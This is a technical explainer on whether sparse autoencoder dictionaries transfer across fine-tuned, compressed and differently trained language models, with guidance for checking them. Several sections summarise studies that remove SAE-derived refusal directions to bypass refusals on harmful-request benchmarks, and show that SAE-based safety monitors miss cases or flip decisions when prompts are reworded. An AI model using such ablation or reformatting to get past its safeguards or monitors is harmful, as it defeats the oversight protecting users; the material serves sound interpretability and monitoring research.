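A dictionary might transfer well simply because the two models have nearly the same activations. Galichin and colleagues tested this explanation by running identical SlimPajama text through both versions of each model. On 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth, the cosine between the two activations was below 0.9. They then looked at only these tokens, using two ratios:

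explained ratio = ‖x_inst − x̂_inst‖² / ‖x_inst − x_base‖²

intersection ratio = |A_base ∩ A_inst| / |A_base ∪ A_inst|

Here x_base and x_inst are the two models' activations on one token, x̂_inst is the SAE's reconstruction of the instruct activation, and A_base and A_inst are the sets of features active in each model. An explained ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the instruct activation than the base activation is. An intersection ratio of 1 means the same features are active in both models.

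The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base SAE captured part of what was different about the instruct model, but its squared error was still 30% to 70% as large as the whole squared difference between the models. The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per token in each model, between 18 and 67 were shared.

Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the dictionary's directions remain useful but the model uses them on different occasions. The toy dictionary from the first section shows how this can leave reconstruction scores such as unexplained variance unchanged. Suppose a token has the activation (4, 0.5) in the base model and (0.5, 4) in the instruct model. With K = 1, the SAE picks "French" for the base model and "recipes" for the instruct model. The squared error is 0.25 both times, even though the two models share no active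 feature.

The low overlap should be interpreted with some caution, because it comes from the tokens on which the models differed most. Galichin and colleagues also don't report how much overlap to expect after small, meaningless changes in the activation. TopK always has some features close to the cutoff, and a slight shift in the activation can change which of them it keeps.

### Refusal features chosen on the wrong model

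Their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is harder to attribute to noise. Base models don't reliably refuse harmful requests, while instruct models usually do. Earlier research had found that a single direction largely controls refusal in an instruct model. This direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Removing it from the activations stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

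Galichin and colleagues looked for this direction in their base SAE for layer 15. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through the base and instruct models and, for each model, ranked the features by how much more active they were on the harmful instructions. The two resulting lists of 64 features had only 5 in common.

They then built an approximate refusal direction from each list, using the non-negative combination of decoder directions that came closest to the true one, and tried both on the instruct model:

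| | Features chosen on the base model | Features chosen on the instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the true refusal direction | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Share of responses to harmful requests still safe after removing the direction | about 70% | about 10% |
| Share of harmless requests refused after adding the direction | under 5% | about 50% |

Before the intervention, all responses to harmful requests were safe. Removing the direction built from the instruct list worked about as well as removing the true direction, even though the two directions were only moderately aligned.

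The dictionary and the steered model were the same in both columns, and only the model the researchers used to choose the features differed. A user who picks features by testing prompts on the base model, or by reading labels based on its activations, may therefore choose poorly even if the dictionary reconstructs the instruct model well.

Some of the difference between the lists may come from the prompt format, which changed along with the model. Base models have no chat template (the fixed tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends), so the researchers used a plain format for the base model. They also needed the true refusal direction to calculate the best combination of features, and anyone who has that direction can steer without the SAE. The experiment covers only one behaviour in one small model.

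Even the better list recovered only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. Some of the shortfall may come from the training text, since other work has found that base-model SAEs trained on chat-focused text can approximate refusal directions.

### Whether fine-tuning adds new features

If fine-tuning only reused old directions, a base model's dictionary could in principle describe the instruct model completely, although the features would have to be selected again. The dictionary would have no features for any new directions that fine-tuning created. The main evidence for new features comes from crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once.

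A crosscoder has one list of feature activations for both models but two decoder directions per feature:

x̂_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

x̂_inst = Σ f_j d_j,inst + b_inst

If a feature helps to rebuild only the instruct model's activations, training should shrink its base direction to zero. Early work with crosscoders found many such features and took them to be concepts that fine-tuning had introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them are artefacts of the L1 penalty, which for each feature is

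f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,inst‖)

One artefact is shrinkage. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero. The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two features, one for each model, that fire together. The penalty for the pair is f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_inst‖, the same as for a single shared feature, so it doesn't favour the shared one.

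Minder and colleagues checked for these cases by measuring how well each apparently instruct-only feature explained the base model's activations, both the part the crosscoder had reconstructed with other features and the part it had missed. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 instruct-only features from the L1 crosscoder failed this check.

They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder length, and splitting a shared concept into two features uses two of these activations instead of one. This crosscoder produced fewer instruct-only features, but most of them passed the check. They included features for requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's feelings.

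These features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues added groups of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the instruct model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the instruct model's normal ones. Over the first few tokens of a response, adding the more instruct-specific half of the features reduced this difference by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%.

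This still doesn't prove that the directions are new. A crosscoder's feature has the same activation in both models, so if the instruct model starts using an old direction in new contexts, the crosscoder may well classify it as instruct-only. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has shifted. Their results are compatible with feature drift, and the evidence so far doesn't rule out a mixture of drifted and new features.

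Where these features fire may matter more to someone reusing a dictionary than where they originated. About 40% of the instruct-only features fired mainly on chat-template tokens. When Minder and colleagues copied the instruct model's activations into the base model at those tokens alone, this closed about as much of the gap as using the most instruct-specific half of the features. A dictionary trained on ordinary documents has been trained on few or no template tokens, so it may be least reliable at the positions where much of the chat behaviour arises.

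### The last layers

Transfer is worst near a model's output. He et al. found no significant loss of quality on the instruct model except at the final layer, where dictionaries of both widths did clearly worse.

*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained matching SAEs on the base and instruct versions at six layers between 1 and 27. Inserting either set into the instruct model changed the loss by nearly the same amount at layers 1 to 23. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base SAE did worse than the instruct SAE, especially on text that the instruct model had generated.

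A likely reason is that the last layers prepare the choice of the next token, which fine-tuning changes most directly. The more reassuring studies did not test these layers. The 2024 group used only middle layers, and Galichin and colleagues stopped about three quarters of the way through the model. The final layers are the worst place to use a base model's dictionary on an instruct model.

### Models fine-tuned for code and mathematics

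Thousands of people publish fine-tuned models, and few of these models will ever have their own SAEs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project from a course run by BlueDot Impact, tested published dictionaries on two such models. One was MetaMath-Mistral-7B, which is Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The other was a Python-coding version of Gemma v1 2B, made from the instruct model, so it was two rounds of fine-tuning away from the model the dictionary was trained on.

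| | Mistral-7B | MetaMath version | Gemma v1 2B | Python version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine with the base model's activations | – | 0.96 | – | 0.67 |
| L0 | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Unexplained variance | 32% | 42% | 3% | 1,127% |
| Loss increase | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Features that never fired | 0.8% | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| Mean correlation of a feature's activations with those in the base model | – | 0.96 | – | 0.39 |

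For the mathematics model, the loss increase is again almost unchanged, but reconstruction is clearly worse. Most individual features still activate similarly in the two models, with a correlation above 0.9 between their activations on the same tokens (last row).

In the Python model, nearly all the features that had been dead on the base model began to fire, mostly weakly. A change like this is a useful warning sign. About a tenth of the ordinary features still had a correlation above 0.8, so a few may carry over even when the dictionary as a whole has failed. The project did not check whether those features were still interpretable.

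All the test text came from the dictionaries' original training data, not from code or mathematics problems. The result for MetaMath therefore shows that mathematics training changed little about how the model handles ordinary text. The dictionary might do worse on the mathematics problems that people give this model.

### Compressed models

Pruning shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. A method called Wanda also considers how large the inputs to each weight usually are, and so does less damage. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's published dictionaries to models pruned in both ways:

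| Model | Pruning | Unexplained variance | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 1.1% | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% of weights | 2.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | magnitude, 50% | 7.7% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 26.7% | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 28.3% | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | magnitude, 30% | 36.9% | 52.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | magnitude, 50% | 53.3% | 57.9 |

Wanda does much less harm than magnitude pruning in both models, but even Wanda more than doubled the error in Gemma 3 1B. That model's overall figures look excellent throughout, though a dominant direction can inflate them. Magnitude pruning also lowers L0, so fewer features fire and a monitor may miss cases.

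Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, compared existing dictionaries with new ones trained on a pruned model. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of Gemma 2 2B and tested layer 12. On the residual stream, the existing dictionary left 13.3% of the variance unexplained and the new one 11.7%, but the existing one increased the loss by less (0.11 against 0.17). On the MLP output, the gap in unexplained variance was wider (36.9% against 25.0%).

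They also tested whether intervening on the dictionary's features could change one fact about a person or city, such as a city's country, without changing others. On the residual stream, the original and retrained dictionaries each did better in three of the six comparisons. On the MLP output, the original did better in all six, even though its reconstruction was worse. Retraining a dictionary for a pruned model therefore doesn't always improve results.

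Gupte and colleagues left quantised models for future work. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, often 8 or 4, and is a very common way to compress a model for download. Gemma Scope reports that 16-bit precision did little harm, but this is weak evidence about 4-bit weights. Anyone using a heavily quantised model has to test the dictionary on it directly.

### Comparing two versions on the same text

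A user can run this kind of test in an afternoon if both versions fit on the available hardware. The aim is to separate the effect of the new text from the effect of the new model, then check the features the project needs.

1. **Compare the activations.** Run the same tokens through both models and calculate the mean cosine at the dictionary's layer. A value near the 0.67 of the Python model is a strong warning. A high value is only mildly reassuring, because a minority of tokens may still differ greatly.

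2. **Score the reconstruction in three settings.** Use the original model on text like the dictionary's training data, the original model on the intended text, and the new model on the intended text. The step from the first setting to the second is the cost of the text, and the step from the second to the third is the cost of the model. Record unexplained variance, L0 and the share of features that never fire, and treat loss increase as supporting evidence. For chats, score template tokens, user text and responses separately.

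3. **Compare the active features.** On each token, calculate the intersection ratio between the two models. To find out how much of the difference is noise, run the original model twice in different number formats and calculate the same ratio between the two runs.

4. **Check the features that matter.** For each feature in the planned monitor or steering setup, correlate its activations in the two models across all tokens. Then read the passages that activate it most strongly in the new model, and see whether the published label still fits.

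Outliers need care in the second step because a change to the model can add or remove them. Delisle and Tan give an extreme example from a vision model, in which they used extra tokens called registers to remove the outliers from the image activations. Overall unexplained variance rose from 1.3% to 41.5%, but outside the dominant direction it rose only from 34% to 43%. Most of the apparent loss of reconstruction quality came from removing a component that had been easy to reconstruct. The user should therefore find the outliers in each model separately, drop any token that is an outlier in either, and compare both the total error and the error outside the dominant direction.

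No study has established how much overlap or correlation is enough. A sensible standard depends on the job, and the fourth step deserves the most weight because it tests the features in use. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) treats any change in a frozen SAE's output as a genuine shift in the model's representations, because the SAE itself cannot adapt. For features near their thresholds, however, that shift may be tiny. If a feature's correlation is low or its top passages have changed, the user should repeat the search for features on the new model, using prompts in the format that the real system will use.

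## Checking that the training data covered the intended use

Galichin and colleagues found that changing the text reduced a dictionary's reconstruction quality about twice as much as changing the model did. Average scores also understate the problem, because a dictionary may have no feature for a concept that seldom occurs in its training text, even if its average score is respectable.

### Why rare concepts lose out

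SAE training minimises the average loss over tokens, so a feature's value depends on how often it helps. If a feature fires on a fraction p of the training tokens and lowers the loss by g each time, it lowers the average loss by p × g.

Suppose a dictionary has room for one more feature. A feature for commas after city names would fire on 1 token in 1,000 and reduce the training loss by 0.5 each time. A feature for the start of a refusal would fire on 1 token in 1,000,000 and reduce it by 50. Averaged over all tokens, the reductions are 0.0005 and 0.00005, so training favours the comma feature, although the refusal feature helps 100 times as much whenever it fires.

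Large dictionaries have the same problem. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but a 34-million-feature dictionary for that model had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. A commenter on the forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* recalls a rule of thumb from Anthropic that a concept occurring once per billion tokens needs a dictionary of about a billion features. By that rule, a dictionary of 64K features covers only concepts that occur at least once in about 65,000 tokens.

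If the SAE has no feature for a concept, it may still reconstruct the concept by combining other features. Without its third feature, the toy dictionary from the first section could still express "French recipes" as "French" plus "recipes", but a user searching for a single feature for the concept would find none. In a real dictionary, the concept may be spread over dozens of features, each of which also fires on unrelated text.

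The concept may also end up in the reconstruction error, x − x̂. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes that changing the features leaves this error unchanged, and uses 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ as a limit on what an analysis of features can establish. Because this measure compares lengths instead of squared lengths, it is stricter than one based on unexplained variance. An SAE that misses 20% of an activation's squared length scores only 55%.

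### Two dictionaries for one chat model

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) directly tested how training text affects an SAE. They trained two SAEs on the same model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one with web text from the Pile and the other with conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Both SAEs took the residual stream entering layer 13 of 24 as input. Each had 32,768 features and a ReLU encoder, and was trained on 400 million tokens. All other settings were identical. The researchers put both datasets into the model's chat format, presenting each Pile passage as a user's message, so template tokens occurred in both.

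| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Unexplained variance | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 18.8% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 24.6% | 0.502 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 19.2% | 0.280 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 25.9% | 0.616 |

Each SAE does better on the kind of text it was trained on. On chats, the Pile SAE leaves about 6 percentage points more of the variance unexplained, a gap that few users would find alarming.

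The difference was much larger for refusal. The researchers computed the refusal direction r from the last-token activations on 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Computing the same difference of averages from the SAE's reconstructions cancels the decoder bias, which leaves

r̂ = Σ μ_i d_i

where d_i is a feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, and μ_i is its average activation on the harmful instructions minus its average on the harmless ones. They kept the k features with the largest |μ_i|, fitted new coefficients c_i by least squares, and measured

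relative error = ‖r − Σ c_i d_i‖² / ‖r‖²

The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to beat a single feature from the chat SAE. The researchers also looked at what activated the top three features in each dictionary:

| Rank | Chat SAE (μ) | Pile SAE (μ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Template tokens at the end of harmful requests (1.55) | Template tokens, often at the end of the assistant's response (1.18) |
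| 2 | The same, often with sexual content (0.92) | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry (0.99) |
| 3 | Template tokens at the end of harmless requests (−0.79) | Template tokens at the end of harmless requests (−0.84) |

They describe these readings as shallow, but someone who used the Pile dictionary to monitor refusals could end up relying on a feature for line breaks in chemistry text.

For steering, they took the feature from each SAE whose direction was closest to r and removed that direction from every token at every layer:

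h′ = h − (h · d)d

Kissane and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Removing the chat SAE's feature bypassed refusals more often than removing the Pile SAE's feature, and slightly more often than removing r itself. The Pile feature seemed to represent harm in general, and often fired on words such as "bomb". They suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm, but too few harmful instructions to justify using one of the SAE's limited number of features for them alone.

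The relevance of the text mattered more than the amount. An SAE trained on only the users' instructions from the chat dataset, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE did. So did an SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text.

The study covers one small model, one layer and an older SAE design. The researchers trained a single SAE on each dataset, without varying the seed or the sparsity, so part of the gap may be due to chance. The steering test measured only whether the model refused. The researchers read some responses to check that the model still worked, but did not measure how harmful the answers were or whether the model lost other abilities.

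Training text can also be too narrow. The chat SAE increased the loss on the Pile by more than twice as much as the Pile SAE did. One guess, given in reply to a reader's comment, is that very narrow datasets would cause more feature splitting, where a dictionary with spare capacity divides one concept into many niche features.

### Leaving one concept out

Chat and web text differ in many ways. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on images. They trained SAEs on a vision model's activations for ten classes of images, then again without the images of tench, a freshwater fish.

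F1 measures how well the features picked out tench by combining precision (the share of flagged pictures that really show a tench) with recall (the share of tench pictures that the features flag). A single TopK feature reached an F1 of 0.98 when the training data included tench, while the best combination of features reached 0.80 when it didn't. For ReLU SAEs, removing tench from the training data lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.74, with precision at 0.94 and recall at 0.61 after the removal. Results for the other nine classes hardly changed.

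A monitor with that precision and recall would miss 39% of cases, but 94% of its flags would be correct, so a team that reviewed only the flagged cases would have no reason to suspect that the monitor was missing any. The result may also be better than is typical, because tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate in the vision model's activations.

*PEAK* (2026) gives a more encouraging example from image generation. Its SAE had only 1,280 features and was trained without any prompts about the video-game character Mario. The researchers found the features whose activations differed between prompts with and without Mario, and used them to guide changes to the image model. A classifier then recognised Mario much less often in the model's images, while recognition of other objects was largely unaffected.

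Users can sometimes detect or remove a concept that was absent from the training data by combining features learned from other concepts. They have to find the combination by comparing examples, though, because it won't have a published label.

### Other languages and specialist text

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared English-only SAEs with SAEs trained on 21 languages, for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Both sets used Wikipedia text and the same design and amount of training. The paper gives that amount as 2.1 billion tokens in one place and about 123 million in another. The researchers steered each model toward a chosen output language by adding the average feature activations for that language minus the average for the other languages.

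On Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual SAEs did better than the English-only ones on every measure of producing the intended language and of translation and summary quality. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were smaller, and the multilingual SAEs were only competitive in how accurately they produced the intended language.

Of the two published dictionaries, Llama Scope produced negligible gains at every layer. Gemma Scope did worse than the multilingual SAEs at the two layers the researchers recommend, but was competitive or better at some others. The researchers attribute Llama Scope's failure partly to its mostly English training text and partly to its design, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

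They also propose a score that a user can calculate before steering anything. It starts with one steering vector per language and the table of correlations between those vectors. If f is the largest eigenvalue of that table divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues, then

separability = 1 − f

A separability near 0 means the vectors for all the languages are nearly the same, so adding one of them can't select a language. Steering consistently failed in such cases. Llama Scope's separability was lower than that of the model's raw activations at every layer, so the dictionary had lost differences between languages present in the model.

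The pattern is similar for specialist text. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, and these explained 15–20% more of the variance on such text than Gemma Scope's SAEs did.

The labelled examples used to build a monitor should also cover its intended use. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) tested toxicity classifiers built on SAE features in five languages. Classifiers did best when trained on examples in the target language and moderately worse when trained on English examples.

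### Text that is unfamiliar to the model

Training text can suit the user's needs but not the model. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that an SAE trained on text unlike anything in the model's own training data learns quirks of the text instead of features of the model. They instead trained SAEs on text that the model generated from only a beginning-of-text token.

They trained two SAEs with different seeds on each dataset and paired up the features one to one. Their score is the share of features whose partner has a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The first models they tested were two base models from the Pythia family, for which instruction-following datasets should be unfamiliar:

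| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

Agreement was highest with the model's own text, but in the smaller model only FLAN made a noticeable difference. Text generated by one Pythia model also worked less well for the other.

Training SAEs on generated text, the intended remedy, lowered agreement across seeds in all five models tested, by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points compared with training on ordinary web text from the Pile. One likely reason is that the generated text lacked variety. The opening tokens of Gemma 2 2B's text covered only 0.4% of the vocabulary.

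SAEs trained on generated text did better on other measures. In five of seven models, they had fewer features that fired indiscriminately on random strings of tokens. Classifiers that used their output were more accurate than classifiers that used the output of web-text SAEs in 12 of 18 comparisons. Cho and colleagues did not test instruct models or check whether individual features were interpretable.

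These results partly conflict with those on refusal, where chat text produced a better dictionary even for a base model, but the two studies measured different things. Unfamiliar text may make a dictionary less repeatable overall and still give it the one feature that a user needs. The evidence justifies checking a dictionary more closely if it was trained on a base model with instruction data, but not rejecting it outright.

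### The same request in a different form

A dictionary may cover a concept, but its features may still activate differently when the wording around that concept changes. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* measured this in its 27 published SAEs, using 1,000 English prompts. The researchers altered each prompt in six ways, including adding irrelevant context, adding a formatting wrapper, and making small changes to punctuation or wording. They recorded how much each feature's activation changed at the same point in the request.

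Features were selected for large changes that usually went in the same direction, then tested on new alterations of the same kinds. They moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features from the same pool. In all 27 SAEs, changes to context or formatting had a larger effect than small edits.

The shifts also affected monitoring. The researchers built two linear classifiers for harmful prompts, one on SAE features from Gemma 3 4B and one on SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B, then altered the prompts without changing the classifiers. Both still did well at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, but 4.2% to 9.5% of their decisions changed. Resetting about 20 of the selected features to their original values removed about 72% of the resulting errors.

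The classifier's score changes by the sum of each feature's weight times its change in activation. On average, the selected features contributed about twice as much to the shifts as the highest-weighted features did, so inspecting those is not enough.

The study did not test whether training text caused these shifts, and a better-documented dictionary might have them too. Test prompts should therefore include the formats the real system will use, such as quoted emails, long documents and standing instructions.

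### Two checks without the training data

The first check, described in the previous section, is to compare how well the dictionary performs on ordinary web text and on the user's own text, using the original model for both so that only the text changes. A large gap is a good reason to look for another dictionary.

A small rise in unexplained variance is only weak evidence that the training data covered the intended use. The Pile SAE left 19.2% of the variance unexplained on web text and 24.6% on chats, yet it had no good feature for refusal. If a concept occurs on 1 token in 1,000 and the SAE explains none of the variance on those tokens, an average of 20% would rise only to about 20.1%. The user should therefore also measure unexplained variance on just the tokens where the concept occurs, such as the last token of each harmful request.

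The check can also give a false positive, because some text is harder for any dictionary to reconstruct, and the model may also handle the text poorly. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a gap in feature activations between widely used languages and those with less training text, and suggests that the model's weakness in the second group may be the cause. If another published dictionary exists for the same model and layer, running it on the same text can help show where a gap comes from, since a gap that appears in only one dictionary probably comes from that dictionary.

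The second check is the one that Kissane and colleagues used, with some changes for a user who has only one dictionary:

1. Write at least 64 pairs of prompts that differ in the concept but are otherwise as similar as possible, and set half of them aside.
2. Use the first half to rank the features by |μ_i|.
3. Compute the direction r from the second half, and find the relative error with the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 features.
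4. Repeat the procedure for a concept that is surely common in the training text, and for a random direction.

With one feature, the relative error is 1 minus the squared cosine between the feature's direction and r, so a cosine of 0.5 leaves 75% of the squared length unexplained. Fitting the random direction shows how much the features can explain by chance. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, 32 unrelated directions would explain about 0.8% of its squared length on average. If the concept needs many more features than the common concept does, the dictionary probably covers it poorly.

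Needing several features isn't always a fault, since the direction may combine several concepts. Harmful requests, for example, differ from harmless ones in topic as well as in whether the model will refuse. The check also works only for concepts the user knows how to demonstrate with examples, so it can't reveal a gap nobody thought to test.

This test also checks only the decoder directions. A feature may have the right direction but fail to fire when it should, as the low recall for tench illustrates. Anyone building a monitor should also measure recall on labelled examples in the language and format of the real system, including cases that the monitor did not flag.

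### What an undisclosed corpus rules out

If the training corpus is public, a user can check whether it contains the intended kind of text before testing the SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used SAEs that the research group EleutherAI had trained on a sample of RedPajama-v2, which is mostly English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Someone who works with Portuguese would therefore know to test those SAEs carefully. Llama Scope's SAEs were trained on SlimPajama, which users can search to count how often a topic occurs.

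Qwen-Scope's users can't check whether the training data covered their intended use, and good test results don't fully make up for that. If a concept has no clear feature, they can't tell whether it was rare in the training text, the dictionary was too small, or this training run happened to miss it. They therefore can't predict whether a wider dictionary trained on the same text would help. They also can't be sure that a public test passage was absent from the training data, so a good score may partly reflect training on that passage.

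If an SAE has no feature for a concept, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, as the London boroughs example shows. The evidence is even weaker when the SAE's training corpus is undisclosed, because the user can't check whether the SAE had a chance to learn the concept.

Text generated by the model can partly substitute for the training data. Cho and colleagues used text generated by a base model as a stand-in for that model's training data. Qwen-Scope's makers describe the training text as pretraining data, so a user could do the same and use the generated text as the baseline in the reconstruction check. This text gives only a rough idea of what was common in the training data. Rare topics, whose coverage is most in doubt, may never appear in a sample of practical size.

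## Choosing among the published widths and sparsity levels

Some releases offer many dictionaries for a single layer. For the residual stream at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope 2 combines four widths with three target L0 values, which makes 12 dictionaries for the same kind of text. A concept with one clear feature in one of them may have five in another and none in a third. The choice also affects steering and monitoring differently.

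### Feature splitting

Wider dictionaries are more likely to split one concept among several narrow features, which is called feature splitting. In an early example, a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters) became three in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case of feature splitting in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 7112 fires on words that start with lower-case "l", and feature 7657 fires on words that start with upper-case "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the best k features for a letter and checked whether adding one more feature raised its F1 by more than 0.03. A second feature clearly improved F1 for L but not for N.

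A split like this does little harm, because a user who finds both features can use them together. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

### Absorption: a general feature with holes in it

Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stops firing on particular cases, because a more specific feature has taken over its direction there.

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word, then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe. In a layer 3 dictionary with 16K features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 looked like a "starts with S" feature, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fired on that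 word instead.

Feature 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

Setting feature 1085 to zero on "short" reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other feature did. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 and repeated the test.

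The sparsity rule explains why training produces this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for everything else about the word "short". Two dictionaries can both reconstruct the activations perfectly:

| Dictionary | General feature adds | "Short" feature adds | Active on "sand" | Active on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s | w | general | general and "short" |
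| Absorbed | s | s + w | general | "short" only |

The absorbed version activates one feature on "short" instead of two, which lowers the JumpReLU loss from the first section by λ each time the word occurs. Reconstruction doesn't get worse, because "short" always starts with S, so one feature can represent both the word and its first letter.

The general feature's decoder direction is still s in both dictionaries, so absorption has little effect on steering with it. But steering with the "short" feature also adds some "starts with S". Absorption is worse for monitoring, which depends on when the general feature fires. A feature for deception could likewise fail to fire on one kind of lie, and its strongest activating passages would not reveal this, because they show only where the feature does fire.

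Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They regard their count as conservative because it includes a case only if the general features do not activate at all and one other feature has by far the largest effect. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, because attention has by then moved the letter information to later tokens.

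### Carrying features between small and large dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a wide dictionary is just a finer version of a narrow one, as it would be if greater width only split features. They moved features between dictionaries, a method they call SAE stitching, using eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

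"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" takes one feature at a time from a larger dictionary and adds its contribution to the smaller dictionary's reconstruction. If the error falls, the feature carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, and the paper calls it novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

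Decoder cosine similarity predicted fairly well whether adding a feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller one would reduce reconstruction error. In GPT-2, features tended to reduce the error if their closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine below 0.7. For Gemma Scope the threshold was 0.4, so no single cutoff suits every release.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no match with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in the 768-feature dictionary. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of them represents the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 3.29 on tokens where this feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error differed less, at 2.52 and 2.23. Chance differences between training runs can't explain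 most of the unmatched features, because 94% of features had a match above 0.7 between two dictionaries of the same size.

The other 879 features overlapped with existing ones. When Leask and colleagues swapped them in for their counterparts, L0 almost always fell. Some of the larger dictionary's features resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features at once, as "French recipes" resembles both "French" and "recipes" in the toy dictionary.

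To find out how common such compounds are, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Its features resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

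The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a feature's parts and picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random features, which made the test easier. Because of this, and because almost half of the variance remains unexplained, the evidence for compound features is weaker than the evidence that small dictionaries miss features.

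Leask and colleagues conclude that no width yields canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of concepts that can't be broken down further. They recommend trying several widths on the task at hand. When they tested classifiers that used a single feature, the effect of width on accuracy varied across the eight datasets, which supports this advice. But they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

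### What Matryoshka training changes

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to keep general features intact as dictionaries grow. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and required several groups, each starting from the first feature, to reconstruct the activation on their own:

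loss = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over several values of m

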